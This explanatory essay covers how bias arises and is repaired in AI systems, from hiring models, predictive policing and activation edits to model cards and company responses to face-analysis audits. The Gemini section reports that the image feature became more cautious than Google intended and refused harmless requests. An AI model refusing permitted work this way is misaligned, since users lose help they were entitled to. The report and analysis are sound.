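A higher guidance weight, w, generally gives better-looking but less varied pictures, closer to the average example of what the prompt describes. Roos and colleagues tested this on a collection of faces in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. With low guidance and few steps, the link between age and sex was weaker in the model's pictures than in its training data, but with high guidance the same model made the link stronger than in the data.

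The number of steps had a similar effect. When the team asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of a lawyer, the share of men varied between 94.9% and 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. Picture quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising. Because of the caption problem, the team did not estimate how many of the lawyers in the training data were men, so the rise is a change in bias but not necessarily amplification. Still, whoever chooses the default settings has some control over the bias, even if the training data is fixed.

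### Comparing models with the world instead of the data

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that models amplify human bias rather than merely mirror it. (Lehr owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from machine learning.) One study they cite compared generated pictures with real-world statistics. Roos and colleagues object that this comparison can't show whether the model amplified the bias in its data or accurately reproduced data that was already more skewed than the world.

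The comparison with the world may matter more to people affected by a model's outputs, and its results are mixed. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) compared ten open-weight language models, which anyone can download, with three large American surveys covering marijuana use, diabetes and income. The models received some details of a person, such as race, sex and age, and supplied the rest, for example by writing a short story that mentioned the person's education, income and drug use. A second model extracted the answers.

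Plečko then split each disparity by cause. In the diabetes survey, one part was a direct effect, the difference between Black or Hispanic people and white people of the same age, sex, education, income, weight and exercise habits. A second part came from differences in education, income, weight and exercise. A third came from differences in age and sex, and it lowered the rate for Black and Hispanic respondents because they were younger. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the effects examined were larger in the model than in the surveys, 30% to 59% were smaller, and 7% to 44% went in the opposite direction.

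A model that reverses the effect of race can still disadvantage Black and Hispanic people. In the survey on drug use, they were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use marijuana monthly than comparable white people. When Google's Gemma 3 27B supplied the education, income and drug use, they were 4.3 points more likely. For diabetes, the direct effect of being Black or Hispanic was to raise risk by 5.7 points in the survey but lower it by 1.8 points in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B, an error that could lead a medical tool to overlook people who need testing. Models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers, so a result for one model is a poor guide to that developer's other models. The study did not include closed models such as ChatGPT.

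### Patrols that follow their own records

In a feedback loop, a model's outputs shape the data used to train it or its successor. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime from past records and police patrol the places it flags. Some records come from residents' calls, and others from offences that officers discover themselves, which they can do only where they patrol. More patrols in a district therefore produce more records there, and the extra records lead to more patrols.

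*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this process to coloured balls in an urn. There is one patrol and two districts, A and B, with the same amount of crime. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for A and black for B.

1. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The patrol goes to the district of that colour.
2. The patrol finds a crime with probability λ, which is the same in both districts.
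3. If it finds one, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because police used to patrol A more. The patrol has a 60% chance of going to A, so on average 60% of the new records come from A. These match the old records, so police can't tell from them that the districts are equal. Chance shifts the proportion of red balls at first, but each new ball changes it less as the urn fills, and the proportion settles. The long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a beta distribution, a standard distribution over values between 0 and 1, with the two starting counts as its parameters. The table gives results for several starting counts.

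| Starting records in A and B | Average long-run share of patrols in A | Middle 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 30% to 86% |
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 600 and 400 | 60% | 57% to 63% |

The right share is 50% in every row. A longer history of unequal patrols keeps future patrols closer to the original 60%. More years of data don't correct this imbalance, because the patrols that collect the data are split in the same proportion.

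In the urn model, one area eventually gets all the patrols if its crime rate is even slightly higher, but not if the rates are equal. If a patrol finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B should get about 52% of the patrols, but it eventually gets all of them. Starting from equal numbers of balls, the next recorded crime has a 52% chance of coming from B. That makes the next patrol slightly more likely to go to B, and the advantage keeps growing.

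Residents' calls weaken the loop because they come from both districts wherever the patrol is, but they don't remove it in the model. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. The difference in patrols then cancels out (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). This worked in their simulations, which assumed that calls and discoveries both reflect the true amount of crime. But they acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime.

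They also ran the urn model with figures from Oakland, California. Two districts started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose to 100% when the model left out residents' reports. The patrols were simulated. The paper's abstract describes runaway loops as "empirically shown", but the work it relies on, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, was also a simulation. Lum and Isaac applied the method behind PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, to Oakland's records and an artificial population of drug users.

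Simulations like these show that the loop follows from certain assumptions, but they can't measure its strength in a real city. Commanders may overrule a forecast, and patrols may deter crime as well as record it. To measure the loop in the field, researchers would need an estimate of crime that doesn't depend on where police go, such as a survey of victims.

### People who follow a biased recommendation

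Many organisations have a person check a model's advice before anyone acts on it. In hiring, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024, according to Resume Builder figures cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The paper's experiment tested whether human reviewers would correct a model's biased recommendations.

The 528 participants worked through 1,526 hiring scenarios for 16 occupations, half of them well paid and half poorly paid. In each scenario they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. The scenarios compared white candidates with Black, Asian or Hispanic ones. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships of student and cultural groups signalled their race. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers chose ones that other people had rated about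 equally good.

The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control the bias. Some participants saw advice that fitted racial stereotypes about who does well-paid work, and others saw advice that contradicted them. Under moderate bias, the recommendations imitated the preferences of three real language models. For well-paid jobs with white and Black candidates, for instance, 83.5% of the stereotypical recommendations favoured white candidates. Under severe bias, every recommendation favoured the same group.

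People chose white and other candidates at about the same rate when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the advice was moderately biased, they followed it closely, whichever group it favoured. When it was severely biased, they chose the favoured group about 90% of the time. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) takes the remaining 10% as a sign that people may notice severe bias but not enough to cancel it. Experience of hiring or of AI made no difference. In some conditions, even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant followed them. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before starting raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by 13%.

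Matching the résumés made the experiment clean, but it also gave participants little reason to reject the advice, since the candidates were equally good. A recruiter who sees a clearly better applicant might ignore it. At Jobindex, the Danish job portal, recruiters who checked the algorithm's recommendations and then searched for themselves came closer to selecting women and men at equal rates than the algorithm did. They evidently didn't just copy it, but unlike the participants in the experiment, they could look beyond its list. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers who ran the experiment, adds that studies of medical diagnosis and of how people perceive emotions have found effects similar to the experiment's. Human review is therefore an unreliable safeguard, especially for close decisions.

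### Bias passed on through model-written data

If an employer trains a new model on decisions that people made with a biased model's help, the old model's bias enters the new model's labels. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that such loops already make bias compound from one generation of models to the next. They cite Wilson and colleagues' experiment as evidence that bias passes from a model to a person, but they cite no test of whether it then passes from the person's decisions to a later model. They also report that many biases have grown in newer models. A loop could cause that, but so could other changes in how developers build models. The trend is also not universal. In Gao and colleagues' CV tests, only the oldest model favoured white or male names.

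The size of any such effect would depend on how much of the new data comes from models. Suppose women make up 67% of the cooks in human-made data and 84% in a model's output. Their share in the next training set would be 68.7% if a tenth of the set comes from the model and 75.5% if half does, before any amplification by the new model.

In a small, direct test of model-written text, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase English learners' best science answers, added 20 of the paraphrases to the training data, and retrained the marking software. On one of the five test questions, amplification rose from 1.56 to 2.23 percentage points, although results varied widely between runs. On the other four, it changed by 0.15 points or less. Adding copies of the learners' real answers also raised amplification on that question, to 2.00 points, so the model's writing can't have been the only cause.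 When GPT-4o instead rewrote the content of other pupils' best answers in the learners' style, amplification fell on four of the five questions. Model-written data may therefore strengthen or weaken a bias, depending on what the developer asks the model to write.

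## Which repairs work, and who can make them

Most repairs change one part of a system, such as its labels, its training examples or the score at which it recommends someone. Changing the wrong part can leave the bias in place. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, adding more women's records didn't fix a hiring model. The organisation that wants a repair may also lack access to the right part. An employer that rents a screening tool usually can't change its training data, though it may be able to change its instructions or cut-off score.

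| Repair | Problem it addresses | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the label | A label that measures groups differently | Developer |
| Add data | Too few examples of a group | Developer, sometimes with a deployer's records |
| Reweight the examples | Past decisions that favoured one group | Developer |
| Set a threshold for each group | A score that misses more people in one group | Developer or deployer |
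| Filter or rebalance pretraining data | Stereotypes in web text | Developer |
| Change post-training | Biased answers that raters can recognise | Developer, or a deployer with the model's weights |
| Add instructions to the prompt | Biased answers in a particular task | Developer or deployer |
| Edit the model's internal activity | Decisions that depend on race or sex | Anyone with the model's weights |

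A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, which the developers of closed models keep private.

### Changing the label

The best-documented repair is to the health-care program that used cost as a proxy for illness. After their study, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, Optum, which checked the result on its own records of 3,695,943 insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training procedure. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

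That figure comes from a trial on stored records, so it doesn't show how much the care of real patients changed. The researchers called it a first step and hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the program. The new label is also imperfect. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so someone who rarely sees a doctor can still look healthier than she is.

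Obermeyer told Nature that the engineering for such a repair is easy, because "you just rerun the algorithm with another variable", and that the hard part is deciding which variable. According to his team's paper, that choice requires a deep understanding of the field, the ability to find and extract the relevant data, and room to experiment. An employer may have all of these and still find no better label.

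A hospital that rented the program could not change the program's label, but it could have made a partial repair with its own records. In one of the team's simulations, the hospital kept the program's scores and, among patients with similar scores, chose those with the worst predicted health. Black patients then made up 26.9% of those enrolled, compared with 19.2% in reality. The hospital would have needed a second model to predict illness and a reason to suspect a problem with the first model.

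### Adding data

More data helps when a group is underrepresented in the data and the new labels are accurate. In its report on the health-care program, Scientific American likewise wrote that collecting more data can correct a fault in the data, but that a faulty assumption in the program calls for an audit.

Sometimes a group is scarce in the data because nobody recorded its cases. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of postpartum depression in the United States, where women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to receive screening or treatment. A model trained on diagnoses can therefore predict a higher risk for white women. More records from the same clinics would repeat the undercount. A developer would do better to pay to screen every woman in a smaller sample, which costs more per record but produces labels that don't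 depend on who usually gets screened.

Deployers often hold records that the developer lacks, so the two may have to cooperate. But only the developer can retrain the model, and the developer needs test data that includes the underrepresented group to find out whether the new records helped.

### Reweighting the examples

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts and leaves the labels alone. In the version that the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed, an example from group g with outcome y gets the weight

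w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

P(g) is the group's share of the examples, P(y) is the outcome's share, and P(g, y) is the share with both. The top of the fraction is the share that would have both if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually does.

Suppose an employer's records cover 50 men and 50 women, and it hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women. Each group makes up 0.5 of the records, and the employer hired 0.4 of all applicants.

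| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 30 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 20 |
| Men rejected | 20 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
| Women hired | 10 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 2 | 20 |
| Women rejected | 40 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |

Each hired woman now counts as two people and each hired man as two-thirds of one. In the weighted data, the employer hired 20 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, so a model can't reduce its loss merely by associating men with being hired.

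The method takes little effort to apply. It needs a record of each person's group and, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes, a model that accepts weights. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that it can preserve more accuracy than changing the labels or leaving out the sensitive attribute, though it makes the process less transparent because it subtly changes the make-up of the data.

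Reweighting can't identify the women the employer should have hired, because it still treats all 40 rejections as correct and only gives them less weight. If the managers hired only women with exceptional records, the ten examples that count double are all exceptional, and a woman who is as good as the hired men may still get a low score.

Reweighting can also do harm when the groups really do differ. Ionescu and colleagues simulated this with accurate labels, so there was no discrimination to undo. In each of 3,000 repetitions they generated 10,000 people, 20% in group A and the rest in group B. An illness affected 13.5% of group A and 10% of group B. Reweighting cut the gap between the groups' false negative rates from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more of the sick people in group A. The share missed there rose from 30.7% to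 36.8%, which is 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group.

Most of the harm falls on group A, the smaller group, because the weights push both groups' predictions towards the overall rate of illness, which depends mostly on the larger group. Group B's predictions have to rise only from about 10% to 10.7%, while group A's have to fall from 13.5%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points with all six types of model the researchers tried, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the harm. When the researchers made the illness rarer in group A than in group B, reweighting helped group A, lowering its false negative rate by 11.2 percentage points.

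If a minority group has more cases of postpartum depression and doctors record them all, reweighting hides some of them. If doctors miss many of the group's cases, the same weights may partly correct the undercount. The developer has to find out which is true before choosing the method, and can't do so from the training data alone.

### A separate threshold for each group

Ionescu and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants equal error rates could instead set a different threshold for each group, although they didn't test this. Suppose a program offers extra care to patients who score 50 or more. Of every 100 sick patients in each group, 10 in group A and 30 in group B score below 50. If 20 of those 30 score between 40 and 49, lowering group B's threshold to 40 leaves 10 missed patients in each group. However, some healthy members of group B would also qualify, and equalising one error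 rate can leave other measures of fairness unequal.

This repair doesn't require retraining the model, so a deployer can make it if they can see the scores and know each person's group. Many deployers lack at least one of these. Some tools return only a recommendation, and some organisations, such as Jobindex, have stopped asking people which group they belong to.

The legal objection is that two patients who both score 45 now get different answers only because of their group. Leslie and colleagues define direct discrimination, also called disparate treatment, as treating people in otherwise similar positions differently because of a protected characteristic. A repair for indirect discrimination can therefore look like direct discrimination. The objection is particularly strong in American hiring, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-offs on employment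 tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Supporters of separate thresholds can reply that people with equal scores aren't in similar positions if the score is biased, as it was in the health-care program. That reply is stronger when an independent measure, such as blood tests, shows the difference in need. Without such a measure, making the score fairer is easier to defend than setting separate thresholds.

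Reweighting avoids part of the objection, because a developer can use people's group membership to calculate the weights and then leave it out of the model's inputs. Ionescu and colleagues did include group membership as an input in their models, and they cite theoretical work suggesting that the effects are less predictable without it.

### Changing what a language model learns

Repairs to a language model's training data take a lot of computation to test, because developers have to repeat pretraining for each one. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) reduced the computation by using very small models, which take just over 30 hours of processor time to train, compared with more than 500 for BERT, which is tiny by current standards. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender swapped, which enlarged the training text by about 59%.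 The model trained on this text stopped becoming more biased during training, and its language ability ended close to the original model's. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so most of the benefit came from the balance between genders rather than the extra text.

The swapping result is more encouraging than those of Yahia and colleagues, who found that removing a data source or keeping only "high-quality" pages raised some bias scores and lowered others. Swapping adds a counterpart to each gendered sentence, while removing Reddit takes away many kinds of sentence at once. But the swapping experiment tested only very small models, and only on stereotype benchmarks. When Trhlik and colleagues applied swapping to already pretrained models, it worked better for gender than for race.

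Filtering out offensive text can also harm the groups it is supposed to protect, by removing text that mentions them. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters on English web pages. One was the list of sexual words that Google had used for C4. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, this list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs caught a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed about them, so that percentage doesn't apply to the web as a whole. It still suggests that developers should have people read a sample of what a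 filter removes.

Post-training is much cheaper than pretraining, and it changes a model's decisions while leaving many of the underlying associations in place. It doesn't always make those decisions more equal. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

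The researchers isolated the effect of post-training by comparing ten pretrained models with their post-trained versions. The advantage for women grew by 396% and that for Black candidates by 413%, while the penalty for disability grew by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the initial gaps were small. The advantage for women, for example, rose from roughly 3% to 13%. Qualifications also had almost no effect on the pretrained models' choices, and a model that chooses nearly at random can't discriminate much. Post-training made the models respond more strongly to everything on the application, including education and experience.

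The difference between the groups is harder to explain this way. Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for a cause in the published post-training data of one model family, Olmo 3. In the safety data, disability came up almost as often as race and gender, but examples containing arguments for disabled people's equal standing were 34% rarer than those for gender and 40% rarer than those for race. This is a correlation in one family, but it fits the idea that post-training mainly helps the groups developers had in mind. Even so, the models treated disabled candidates far better than human employers had in earlier experiments, where such candidates received 41% fewer positive responses.

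### Instructions and edits to a finished model

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, points out that a deployer using a closed model can do little more than change the prompt. An instruction not to discriminate is easy to add, but Karvonen and Marks found that it can fail once the prompt describes a real company. They tested four versions of the instruction, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. When they added details about Meta, the average gap across the four versions rose from 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of Black applicants in Mistral Small, one of four open-weight models they tested.

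Other wording has done no better. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested asking the model to explain its decision and including a statement in favour of diversity. Neither reduced bias consistently, and asking for an explanation made a model up to 40% less likely to hire any candidate. Deployers can also remove names before the model reads an application. The software in the Japanese study removed every name, but this approach has the same weakness as Isley and colleagues' redacted files.

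Karvonen and Marks had more success with a four-step method that works on the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads.

1. Run the model on texts that differ only in signs of race or sex, and average the activations for each group.
2. Take the difference between the two averages, scale it, and treat it as a direction, u.
3. Find the point b halfway between the groups along that direction.
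4. Whenever the model reads an application, move each activation v to the halfway point:

new v = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction. If one group averages 3 and the other −1, b is 1. An application at 2.5 and another at −0.5 both move to 1, and the rest of each activation stays the same. The model can no longer use that direction to tell the two applicants apart.

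With this edit, the gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even with the company details and the strict limit on candidates that had made the instructions ineffective. The edit also reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using texts that stated or signalled race more openly. On a general test of knowledge, two models' scores fell by less than half a percentage point, but those of the two Gemma 3 models fell by 1.1 and 3.7 points.

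Trhlik and colleagues doubt repairs like this one because such repairs may remove only the bias that simple tests detect. Karvonen and Marks partly answer that doubt by measuring decisions, which are what matter to an applicant. But they tested only two races and two sexes, and an employer can't apply the edit to a closed model unless the developer offers it. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) describes such methods as less widely used than older ones.

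A later study, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), edited activations along a direction that represented expertise, which changed the hiring rate of every model it tested. This supports the idea that edits can change hiring decisions. However, the study found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups, so it isn't a second test of whether edits remove bias.

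### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that generated pictures of people. Google had tuned it to show a range of people rather than mostly one kind. Within three weeks users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) also reported apparent refusals to show white people. Google then stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and published an explanation the next day.

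In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the failure. The tuning had not allowed for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people, and the model had over time become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. He wrote that a user who asks for football players probably wants a variety of people, but one who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in a particular historical setting should get exactly that.

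Raghavan didn't say how the tuning worked, so outsiders can't tell from his account whether the fault lay in the training examples, in hidden instructions or elsewhere. But his first cause shows that Google corrected two different kinds of request in the same way. A request for "an engineer" leaves the person's sex and race open, so Google had to choose some mix, while a request for a German soldier of 1943 leaves much less open. Tests that covered only the first kind of request would have shown an improvement.

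Only Google could make the repair, and its quickest option was to switch the feature off, much as it had earlier blocked certain labels in Google Photos. This stopped the offensive pictures immediately but also took the feature away from everyone who had been using it without trouble.

### What developers write down

A deployer can choose a suitable repair, or a different product, only if it knows how the developer built the model. Datasheets and model cards are meant to provide this information. A datasheet explains why a dataset was created, whom it covers, how it was collected and labelled, and which uses suit it. A model card describes a trained model, including its training data, intended uses, test results and known limitations. If a hospital had read on a model card that the health-care program's label was total cost, it could at least have asked whether cost was a fair measure of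 illness for all its patients.

Developers fill in model cards unevenly. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards from an October 2022 snapshot of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than half of the site's models had no card, but the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

| Section of the card | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
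|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

About one card in twenty had a limitations section that discussed faults in the data, such as bias or poor coverage. These made up fewer than a third of the limitations sections. The evaluation sections tended to give one overall result rather than results for each group. The researchers found the sections by searching for keywords, so they may have missed relevant remarks elsewhere.

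Writing a model card takes little time. A Hugging Face employee averaged 40 minutes on each of 42 detailed cards for the study. That excludes testing the model on different groups, which is probably the larger obstacle for a small developer. Developers may also be reluctant to document some problems. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

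Later studies suggest that more cards now mention bias, but their samples differ. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found some discussion of bias or ethics in the documentation of 35% of the models, and companies' own cards were generally fuller than those on Hugging Face. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that about 60% of 100 Hugging Face cards had a section on bias and fairness, though it was often superficial.

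Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models score the public documents of 50 models on a 100-point scale, and several leading developers, including Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI, reached about 80. Tests for bias were worth only 3 points, so a developer could publish none and still score 97. Even a full account of such tests may not be enough for an employer. *Position* (2026), which proposes a separate "fairness card", notes that model cards don't require developers to disclose the prompts they used. Karvonen and Marks' results show how much a few extra lines in a prompt can change.

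## How companies have answered findings of bias

A company that learns of bias in its product can accept the finding, dispute the test, or say that customers are using the product wrongly. Its response does not always match what it does to the product. Some companies have made repairs while rejecting the criticism, and one apparently made repairs without replying.

| Company and product | Accepted the finding? | Disputed the test or conclusion? | Pointed to users? | Repair |
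|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, face analysis | Yes | Reported a much lower error rate of its own | Only to offer them guidance | New version 66 days after private notice |
| Microsoft, face analysis | Yes | No | Only to offer them guidance | New version after 189 days |
| Face++, face analysis | No known reply in English | No known reply | No known reply | New version after 190 days |
| Amazon, face analysis | No | Yes | Said police should use a 99% threshold | Update two months before the finding became public |
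| Optum, health-care program | Reproduced the disparity | Called the conclusion misleading | Yes, the hospital and its doctors | Trial repair before publication |
| Google, photo labels | Yes, with an apology | No | No | Blocked the label in 2015, with the block still in place in 2023 |

These cases are not a random sample. They became public because outsiders could test the product or because a customer's complaint spread, and both are more likely with a famous company. Faults that a company finds and fixes before release rarely make the news. For example, Google's testers found that its Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and the company fixed this before releasing the feature. The public knows about it only because someone who had worked at Google told The New York Times, which reported it in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*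 (2023). Also missing are faults that nobody looks for, which companies have had no outside pressure to repair. The table also leaves out companies whose main answer came in court, such as Workday, or in a statistical argument about fairness, such as Northpointe. It shows the range of answers, but not how often companies repair their products.

### New versions after *Gender Shades*

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 on the three original companies' products, using the same portraits of members of parliament. It added products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company.

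| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Days from private notice to new version | Days from public naming to new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 66 | 14 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 189 | 137 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 190 | 138 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | | |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | | |

The usual figures of 66, 189 and 190 days don't start from the audit's public release. They start from 19 December 2017, when the researchers sent the companies the paper privately, without company names in it. The New York Times named the companies on 9 February 2018. Microsoft announced its new version on 26 June, which fits both counts. (Buolamwini and Gebru's project page gives 22 December as the date of the private notice, which would make each of the longer counts three days shorter.)

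Error for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies didn't have to give up general accuracy to help the group with the worst results. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate in all three products, as Buolamwini told a committee of the US Congress (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019). The test excluded faces that the software failed to detect, so it could not measure that kind of failure.

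IBM responded fastest and had the most left to fix. Bend Bulletin's *Facial recognition technology is accurate — if you're a white man* reported that the company had promised a nearly tenfold improvement for darker-skinned women. IBM's own test put the error rate for this group at 3.46%, a tenth of the earlier 34.7%. But IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found that the error rate had halved.

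Microsoft described its fix in more detail than the other companies did. Its team expanded the training data and the benchmarks, collected more pictures with attention to skin tone, sex and age, and improved the classifier. Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher, in effect distinguished representation bias from historical bias. She called the fix mainly a technical challenge and said it was harder to know what to do when a system reflects a biased society.

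Collecting the extra faces also caused problems. IBM later released a million faces for studying diversity, taken from the photo site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use. In 2019, contractors collecting face scans for Google reportedly targeted homeless people and students to find more people with dark skin. The New York Times reported that Google executives called this "very disturbing".

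### Whether public naming caused the repairs

Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the first audit had motivated the companies to act. They suggested that naming several competitors at once helps, because if one improves its product, the others look worse. The results for Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, seem to support their conclusion. FedScoop's *Study finds biases in Amazon Rekognition's facial analysis tool* described the two as "a kind of control group", and both had error rates close to those the named companies had a year earlier.

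Amazon and Kairos make a poor control group, though. The researchers tested them only once, so nobody knows how fast their products had been improving. The researchers also didn't choose them at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with *Gender Shades*, so Kairos knew about the problem even though the study hadn't named it. Amazon had some warning too, since Buolamwini wrote to the company in June 2018, two months before the test.

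The audit may have hurried the release of IBM's new version or changed its final tests, but it can't have started the project. By February 2018, IBM had been working on the new version for eight or nine months, so the work began well before the researchers sent their results. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said in MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", although IBM had used the paper's benchmark to check it. Microsoft likewise said in February that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy.

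Even if the audit caused the other repairs, the dates don't show how much of the effect came from public naming and how much from the private notice seven weeks earlier. A proper test would choose at random which of many companies to name, and measure all the companies' products before and after the naming.

The follow-up is much better evidence that repair was possible. Three companies had cut a large disparity within about six months of hearing about it, which makes it hard for a competitor to argue that the technology of the time made such errors unavoidable. The improvement may be smaller than it appears, however. Although the researchers had not shared the test set, the first paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild it, and a product tuned to those portraits might do less well on other faces.

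### Amazon's objections

Amazon replied the day after the follow-up became public in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the paper and the news coverage of it misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected to the function the researchers had tested, their treatment of confidence scores and the age of the software.

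Wood pointed out that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses characteristics such as a person's sex, while police use facial recognition, which looks for matching faces. He was right that error rates for one don't apply to the other. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about The New York Times, which had reported the results mainly as a story about police software. The researchers had contributed to this confusion by writing that they wanted to expose weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products".

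This limits what can be concluded from the result, but it doesn't make the result wrong. Amazon sold facial analysis as well, and an error rate of 31% for one group is a serious fault in that product whoever buys it. Wood also said that the two functions were "completely different" in their technology and training data. VentureBeat reported that about two dozen researchers disputed this in an open letter. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon. They argued that researchers regard the functions as closely related and can use the same collections of faces to train both, so bias in one is "cause for concern in the other". That is a good reason to test the recognition software for bias, but it doesn't show what the test would find.

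ITIF added that police don't use software to work out the sex of people they meet. Buolamwini replied that police could use sex to narrow a search. Her testimony cites an Intercept investigation, which reported that IBM had given New York police tools to search video by hair colour, skin tone and facial hair. Police have evidently had uses for facial analysis, though this example doesn't involve Amazon or the sex of the people in the video.

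The objection about confidence has more to it. Amazon's software returns a confidence score with each guess, and its documentation recommended a threshold of at least 99% wherever a mistake could harm the person in the picture. The researchers had counted every guess, however uncertain. IBM's figures show how much this can matter: 17.0% error with every answer counted and 3.46% with only the confident ones. (ITIF uses the same pair of figures, but wrongly gives 17% as the result of the first audit, which had found 34.7%.)

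However, a confidence threshold can hide a disparity as well as reduce it. Suppose a program is tested on 100 women from each of two groups. With a 99% threshold, it gives an answer for 95 women in group A and 50 in group B, and gets one wrong in each group. The error rates are about 1% and 2%, which looks nearly fair, but half of group B got no answer. Anyone who tests with a threshold therefore has to report how many people in each group fall below it. Buolamwini also pointed out that software can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

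A recommended confidence threshold protects people only if customers use it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's few publicly known police customers, told Gizmodo: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later said that it used the software only for leads and that officers made the decisions. An analyst in neighbouring Clackamas County had described the product's documentation as "very lacking or wrong". Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* includes both statements. Amazon responded by praising Washington County as a good example of how the technology could help police. That praise is hard to reconcile with Amazon's criticism of researchers for ignoring the threshold, since the county ignored it in criminal investigations.

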